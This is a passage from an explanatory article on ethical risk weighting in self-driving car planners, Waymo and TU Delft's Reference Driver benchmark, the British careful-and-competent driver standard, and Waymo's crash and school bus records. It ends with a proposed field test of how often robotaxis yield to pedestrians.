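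Dangerous moments are rare in the recordings, so the ethical cost is almost always close to zero and the policy has few chances to learn from it. Li and Okhrin therefore made training return more often to moments that the policy had predicted badly. Each moment's priority is:

priority = w × reward error + (1 − w) × cost error

The weight w shifts towards the larger error, within limits. Suppose the reward error is 0.1 in both an ordinary moment and a near miss, but the cost error is 0.02 in the ordinary moment and 0.5 in the near miss. The priority is then about 0.087 for the ordinary moment and 0.433 for the near miss, so training could revisit the near miss about five times as often.

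The team trained the policy in simulation on 1,300 scenarios recorded by Waymo and tested it on 75 others. The table shows the average results at the strictest cost limit.

| Training | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| EthicAR, only the car's own risk | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| EthicAR, everyone's risk | 0.071 | 0.029 |
| Everyone's risk, without the replay method | 0.165 | 0.049 |

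Counting everyone's risk cut the risk to others by 82%, while counting only the car's own risk cut it by 75%. Most of the benefit therefore came from making the car avoid danger to itself, which also helped the people around it. The extra benefit from considering others is uncertain, because results varied widely between scenarios.

Li and Okhrin conclude that concern for others also makes the car safer. Their results support this at the two stricter limits, but at the loosest one the selfish version had the lower risk to itself (0.025 compared with 0.031). The comparison may also be unfair, because the ethical cost adds up three terms and the selfish cost has only one, so the same numerical limit could force the ethical version to drive more cautiously.

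In one test scene, the car followed a cyclist in heavy oncoming traffic. The policy trained without a risk cost tried to overtake with very little room, while EthicAR stayed behind. Staying behind was the considerate response, but this is only one scene, and the study's figures for risk to others don't separate cyclists and pedestrians from motorists.

The method is less suited to someone waiting to cross. If the car's planned path would not overlap with the person's most likely path, the risk calculation sets the probability of a collision to zero. A pedestrian whom the system expects to stay at the kerb therefore adds no risk to the calculation, even if they might step out, and a larger weight would not change that. The Munich planner considers a range of possible movements, so it would usually assign the pedestrian a small risk, but it still has no term for their fair claim to cross.

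### How much the harm estimates matter

All these planners need to estimate how badly a crash would hurt someone, and a small error can change the decision. In the example with paths A and B, the estimated harm to the occupant on path B was 0.4. The table shows what happens if only that estimate changes.

| Method | Chooses path B if the occupant's harm is below |
|---|---|
| Minimise total risk | 0.36 |
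| Minimise the largest individual risk | 0.45 |
| Bayes and equality, equally weighted | 0.48 |

All three methods agree if the true harm is below 0.36 or above 0.48, so better crash data could sometimes matter more than the choice of ethical principle. Between those values, who bears the risk depends on which principle is used.

Geisslinger and colleagues accept that their risk model is simplified and that any bias in it would affect the car's decisions. They argue that researchers should still make a start, even though perfect solutions will probably never exist. This is a fair defence of further research, but it would not justify using the planner on public roads. Developers would first need to check that its decisions stay the same across the plausible range of harm estimates.

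The results may also be worse on real roads because the simulations are easier in some ways. The Munich planner considers uncertainty about where people will go but not the chance that the car fails to detect them. Li and Okhrin assume that the car reliably detects nearby road users. They estimated collision probabilities for pedestrians and cyclists from the paths they actually took in the recordings, with some random error added. A real car cannot know those paths in advance, and Li and Okhrin plan to add predictions of their movements. HKUST says the Hong Kong team is discussing further tests with possible partners.

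### Should local custom set the weights?

The weights are moral choices, and none of the teams claims to have found the right ones. Li and Okhrin treat road users equally in the ethical cost but say developers can easily add weight for vulnerable people. Geisslinger and colleagues want a social consensus on the weights among all road users, informed by studies of what individual users prefer. They also consider letting the weights vary between countries or even individuals, but say more research is needed on how much they should depend on culture. Individual choice is the weakest of these options because people tend to prefer buying cars that protect their occupants, and much of the added risk would fall on people who had no say.

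Yang Hai, who led the Hong Kong team, proposes adjusting the weights to local norms so that cars "drive like locals". He notes that some countries put more emphasis on protecting vulnerable road users and others on keeping traffic moving, and that liability law also varies. The team is building a dataset of driving patterns and social expectations in different regions.

A planner that minimises total risk switches from path A to path B when the pedestrian's risk is weighted at least 1.12 times as heavily as the occupant's. If one city set this weight at 1 and another set it at 1.2, the same pedestrian would face four times as much risk from the same car in the first city.

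Local opinion could explain such a difference. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese prefer killing pedestrians over passengers when autonomous cars fail* reports that, in the Moral Machine results, Japanese respondents were more inclined than Chinese respondents to spare pedestrians over passengers. But this would not justify the difference to pedestrians, who are equally vulnerable in both countries.

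Driving patterns are an even worse guide than opinions. A developer who interpreted Milwaukee drivers' low rate of yielding as a local preference would give pedestrians less weight where they already get the least consideration. Recordings also reflect drivers' choices much more than pedestrians', and drivers' choices can change within a few years, as they did in Gainesville.

The best argument for local adjustment is that people's behaviour and expectations differ from place to place. The car should use knowledge of those differences only in its predictions (M in the successor representation), where it improves safety without making anyone's injury count for less.

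Local governments also have a legitimate say in how much delay to accept for safety, provided people who walk and cycle take part in the decision. They could give vulnerable road users more weight than a car's occupants, but should not be able to give them less.

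## The careful and competent driver as a test

In the cases so far, human drivers or raters mostly gave a driving policy something to learn. A developer or regulator can also use a human driver as a standard and ask whether the policy handles a situation at least as well as a careful person would. To run that comparison in a simulator, they need a precise description of what the careful person would do.

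In June 2026, Waymo and Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) published a mathematical model of how people avoid collisions, which Waymo calls the Reference Driver (ReD). Waymo (2026) describes it as a "careful, competent human driver benchmark" and uses it to assess how well its robotaxis avoid crashes.

### How the Reference Driver brakes or swerves

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) simulates a driver who expects and prefers an uneventful trip in the middle of the lane. Like the Hong Kong planner, the model is based on active inference, in which people act to avoid surprise. An oncoming car that drifts over the centre line is surprising, so the driver acts to make the rest of the trip unsurprising again.

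The simulation moves in steps of 0.2 seconds. At each step the driver judges the movement of a car ahead by how fast its image grows in the eye, which is roughly:

growth rate = width × closing speed / distance²

The simulated driver cannot detect growth in the visual angle of the car ahead if it is slower than 0.00215 radians per second. If that car is 1.72 metres wide and 50 metres away, the driver therefore notices the gap closing only when the difference in speed exceeds about 11 km/h. At 100 metres, the difference must exceed about 45 km/h.

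The driver's belief about the other car consists of 75 guesses at its position and movement. New observations update the guesses, and the model projects each one up to six seconds ahead, with random variations in steering and braking. Some of these projections always end in a crash, so weighting them all equally would make the driver brake for every car in the next lane. The model therefore gives more weight to futures in which the other driver follows traffic norms, such as keeping in lane or giving way at a junction. Once the other driver breaks a norm, the model drops this weighting and considers any movement the car could physically make.

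The driver does not react at once. Surprise accumulates from step to step:

new total = old total + λ × surprise

Surprise here measures how much worse the current plan looks than the best possible outcome, and λ sets how fast surprise accumulates. When the total reaches 1, the driver makes a new plan. The model generates 100 candidate plans, keeps the ten best, generates 100 more like them, and does this for ten rounds. A plan loses points for departing from the desired speed, braking or steering harshly, leaving the lane, following too closely and, most heavily, colliding or leaving the road.

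In one run, the driver follows another car at 54 km/h with a gap of 1.5 seconds, and the car in front brakes hard. The driver takes 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise to react, and 0.2 seconds to move a foot between pedals, so the car begins to slow after 1.4 seconds. Braking alone is enough, and it carries a smaller penalty than changing lanes. At 90 km/h with a one-second gap, braking alone might not prevent the crash, so the driver also swerves.

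### Fitting the model to people who sometimes crashed

Schumann and colleagues adjusted 13 of the model's parameters by hand until it behaved like people in two situations. In one, the car ahead brakes suddenly. In the other, an oncoming car steers across the road, as in a driving simulator experiment at the University of Leeds. Without changing the parameters, they then tested the model on a third situation, from a simulator study in Guelph, Canada, in which a car turns right on a red light into the driver's path.

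The model's median reaction times in the Canadian scenes were generally within 0.2 seconds of the human ones. Like people, it also tended to crash when the turning car came through without stopping. This is good evidence that the model generalises, though the researchers had written the relevant norm into each scene, so the third situation was not entirely new to it.

The model is designed to reproduce human failures. When the oncoming car in the Leeds experiment headed straight for them, most participants crashed, and the model crashed in 82.3% of runs. Having it evaluate ten times as many plans cut that to 51.6%. When the researchers removed the assumption that others follow norms, the model avoided nearly every crash at the Canadian junction, because it no longer waited for the other car to give way.

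These results are more convincing as evidence that the model represents human drivers than that it represents careful ones. The paper compares the model with what the participants did, and offers no evidence that they were more careful than other people. The model does leave out distraction, and distraction may explain why about one in ten Canadian participants crashed in the harder version without any noticeable reaction. Calling the model "an attentive driver of ordinary skill" would be a safer description than Waymo's.

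Pedestrians are also missing from the analysis. In all three situations, the danger comes from another vehicle, which never responds to what the driver does. Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that the model puts no limit on how well a driver notices sideways movement, such as a pedestrian stepping into the street, and that it ignores rain, darkness and glare. The penalty for a collision depends on the speed of impact, not on whether the car hits a person or a lorry.

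### Scoring a car against the model

Engineers recreate a dangerous moment in simulation, put the reference driver in the robotaxi's place, and compare whether each one crashes and how hard. The process needs no human annotators, so Waymo says it could cover thousands of scenarios. The company's announcement gives no scores.

Waymo made such a comparison after a crash in January 2026, when one of its cars hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The company said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. Using a model it had developed earlier, it estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If the estimate is right, the car reacted much better than an attentive driver would have.

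But in the comparison, the human driver is going at the same speed as the robotaxi when the child appears. A careful driver passing double-parked cars outside a school might already have been going more slowly. By the simplified calculation for a child behind a parked van, 17 mph (27 km/h) is slow enough if the child walks out briskly, but too fast if the child runs. Waymo says ReD can also represent drivers who anticipate danger and slow down early, but the three published comparisons with human drivers do not test that.

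Waymo also helped to develop the benchmark. Four of the paper's seven authors worked for the company, and the preprint, *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), discloses that Waymo paid TU Delft for part of the research. Two of the Waymo authors had also worked on the Leeds experiment, though the Canadian data came from a separate group. None of this makes the model wrong, and anyone can examine the code under a non-commercial licence.

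Schumann and colleagues found the results very sensitive to λ and to the size of the collision penalty, so it matters who sets these values. A lower λ makes the reference driver react later, which makes any car compared with it look better. Arkady Zgonnikov of TU Delft, a co-author of the paper, suggests in IO+'s *TU Delft research makes self-driving cars safer and more human* (2026) that the model could help set clear and measurable requirements for manufacturers. If it is used that way, a regulator, not a manufacturer, should choose the values and keep some test scenes secret.

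### The standard in British and American law

The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that British law already judges human drivers against the standard of a careful and competent driver. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies the same standard to automated vehicles by requiring the government to write safety principles. These must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and roads safer than they would be without those vehicles.

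The government's draft, published in June in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), sets the minimum standard at that of a careful and competent driver. This is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. The Law Commissions had earlier considered requiring vehicles to match a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or simply to be safer than the average driver. In a previous consultation, 56% of respondents supported "competent and careful" and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a higher standard.

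The draft contains no numerical target. The department argues that trials in Britain will be too small to show statistically whether a car meets one, and that crash figures arrive too late to help with authorisation. The draft instead sets out ten principles for how cars should behave. Cars should follow traffic law and the Highway Code, anticipate hazards, behave predictably and avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to one group of road users. They should interact safely with everyone, which includes "being considerate around" pedestrians, cyclists, children, older adults and disabled people.

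Under one principle, if a developer uses data from human drivers or compares a car with them, those drivers should be sufficiently representative of British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who "follow traffic rules". Read strictly, this would stop a company from justifying rolling stops or speeding by pointing out that most people do it.

Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, object that "be considerate around" sounds weaker than the careful and competent standard it is supposed to express. They are right that the phrase is vague, but it is one of the few in any standard that requires more than avoiding a crash. The trade association techUK, in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, supports the draft and wants further guidance on how to apply it.

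The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the department is analysing the responses. The final version needs Parliament's approval, and the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects the government to present it in 2027. A United Nations regulation with a similar standard could take effect early in 2027.

The United States has no equivalent yet. According to an opinion article in Streetsblog, NHTSA said in July 2026 that it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles. The article argues that the standards should cover exceptional situations, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light, as well as ordinary driving.

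### A perfect collision record and no yielding

Suppose an old man stands at a marked crossing and clearly means to wait on the kerb until the road is empty. A robotaxi approaches at 50 km/h and drives past him. Engineers then put the Reference Driver in the robotaxi's position.

It would probably drive past too. Its published preferences have no term for giving way, and the points it loses for changing speed are:

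speed penalty = (actual speed − desired speed)² / (2 × 0.5²)

With speeds in metres per second, a driver who stands still when the desired speed is 13.9 m/s loses about 386 points at every step. The driver would accept that loss to avoid hitting someone, since the penalty for a collision at 10 m/s is 10,000 points. But if the old man is very unlikely to step out, the driver loses points by stopping without gaining any.

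The robotaxi therefore behaves like the reference driver, and it passes because neither crashes. It could repeat this a thousand times without yielding once and still have no collisions on its record. The British draft would handle this case better, because the Highway Code advises drivers to give way to people waiting at a zebra crossing. An assessor would still have to look for failures to yield, since crash reports don't record them.

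### Waymo's crash record

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than the human drivers.

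Companies must report scrapes that an ordinary driver would ignore, so the researchers had to make the companies' records comparable with those for human drivers. They read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rate as 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

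With only 64 crashes, the true reduction could be from about 60% to 76% allowing for chance alone, and errors in judging the reports would widen that range. By city, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven relatively little.

Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. A common worry about stopping for a pedestrian is that the car behind will not stop in time. The second figure suggests that cautious driving need not lead to more of these crashes, though it does not measure how often Waymo's cars yielded.

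The evidence on people outside cars is less independent. IIHS found 81% fewer crashes with injuries but gives no separate figures for pedestrians and cyclists. The Department for Transport repeats Waymo's own claims of 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, and 82% fewer with cyclists and with motorcyclists, over 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. An analysis of insurance claims found 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles, but it too used data that Waymo provided.

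These reductions are large enough that Waymo's cars very probably injure fewer people than average drivers would on the same streets. It is unclear whether they are as safe as careful drivers, because the human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, and nobody has measured a crash rate for careful drivers on the same roads.

### Crosswalks, school buses and assertive driving

Some driving failures, such as not yielding to pedestrians, seldom cause a crash. In December 2024, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler reported that Waymo cars had repeatedly failed to stop for him at a marked crossing in San Francisco. His attempts at one crossing cannot establish how often the whole fleet yields, but they are better evidence of it than crash statistics are.

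The evidence about school buses is better. American states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing the road. In November 2025, Austin's school district, whose buses carry cameras, told Waymo that the company's cars had illegally passed stopped buses 19 times since the school year began. In one case a pupil was still in the road. NHTSA had already opened an investigation after a similar incident in Atlanta.

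In December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles, as Tesla had recalled cars over rolling stops. Waymo had finished installing the remedy, a software update, the month before, but the district then reported more violations. None of the 19 incidents caused a collision, so the miles driven during them would count as safe in a study like the IIHS one.

A school bus with flashing lights is an easier test than an old man at the kerb, because the signal is unmistakable and the law leaves no discretion. A careful driver also knows that the lights are there to protect children, and would pass a school bus slowly even if its lights had failed, so correcting the policy's response to the lights would not show that it had learned anything about children.

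The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Waymo had also made its cars more assertive, for instance in changing lanes and claiming their turn in traffic. Waymo said that overly passive cars held up other traffic. This is a reasonable aim, since a car that hesitates when it has priority confuses the people around it, and the British draft also calls for predictable behaviour.

A policy that waits less for other cars may also wait less for pedestrians. Published crash figures cannot show whether this has happened, partly because the IIHS study ends in 2024, before the reports of assertive driving. Researchers could find out by comparing how often the cars yielded to pedestrians before and after the change.

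### A test of transfer

A city or university could measure those rates with staged crossings like those in Gainesville, counting robotaxis and human-driven cars separately at the same crossings and times of day, so that differences between streets cannot explain the result.

The human-driven cars provide a benchmark for the average driver, but a benchmark for the careful driver requires people chosen for how well they drive. According to the Department for Transport, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Testers could recruit such drivers and have them follow the same routes without telling them which pedestrians are part of the study.

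The testers should report separate results for adults, children, wheelchair users and cyclists. They should use dummies on a closed track wherever a real person would be at risk. They should also swap pedestrians who differ only in appearance, as the Portland researchers did. Some encounters should be unlike those the policy was trained on, such as a person stranded in the middle of a road with no crossing. Others should involve somebody who stands at the kerb but doesn't want to cross.

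One way to score the results is to calculate how much of the distance between average and careful drivers the car has covered:

share of gap closed = (car − average) / (careful − average)

The table uses invented figures for how often each kind of driver stops.

| Encounter | Average drivers | Careful drivers | Car | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult waiting at a familiar crossing | 30% | 80% | 75% | 90% |
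| Child waiting at a familiar crossing | 45% | 95% | 80% | 70% |
| Adult stranded mid-road, no crossing | 40% | 90% | 45% | 10% |
| Person at the kerb waiting for a bus | 5% | 5% | 60% | Does not apply |

This car would look considerate if we counted only its stops at familiar crossings. But it hardly responds to the stranded adult, and it often stops for people who are only waiting for a bus. It has probably learned to stop for people beside painted lines. If a policy had acquired a careful driver's sensitivity, its results would stay close to the careful column in every row, including the last.

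Testers need about 200 encounters with each group of drivers to distinguish a yielding rate of 80% from one of 90%, and they need a separate set of encounters for each row of the table. That is a few weeks' work for a small team at a busy crossing. The testers should not tell the company which crossings they are using, and they should repeat the counts after major software updates, because an update can change how every car in the fleet responds to pedestrians.
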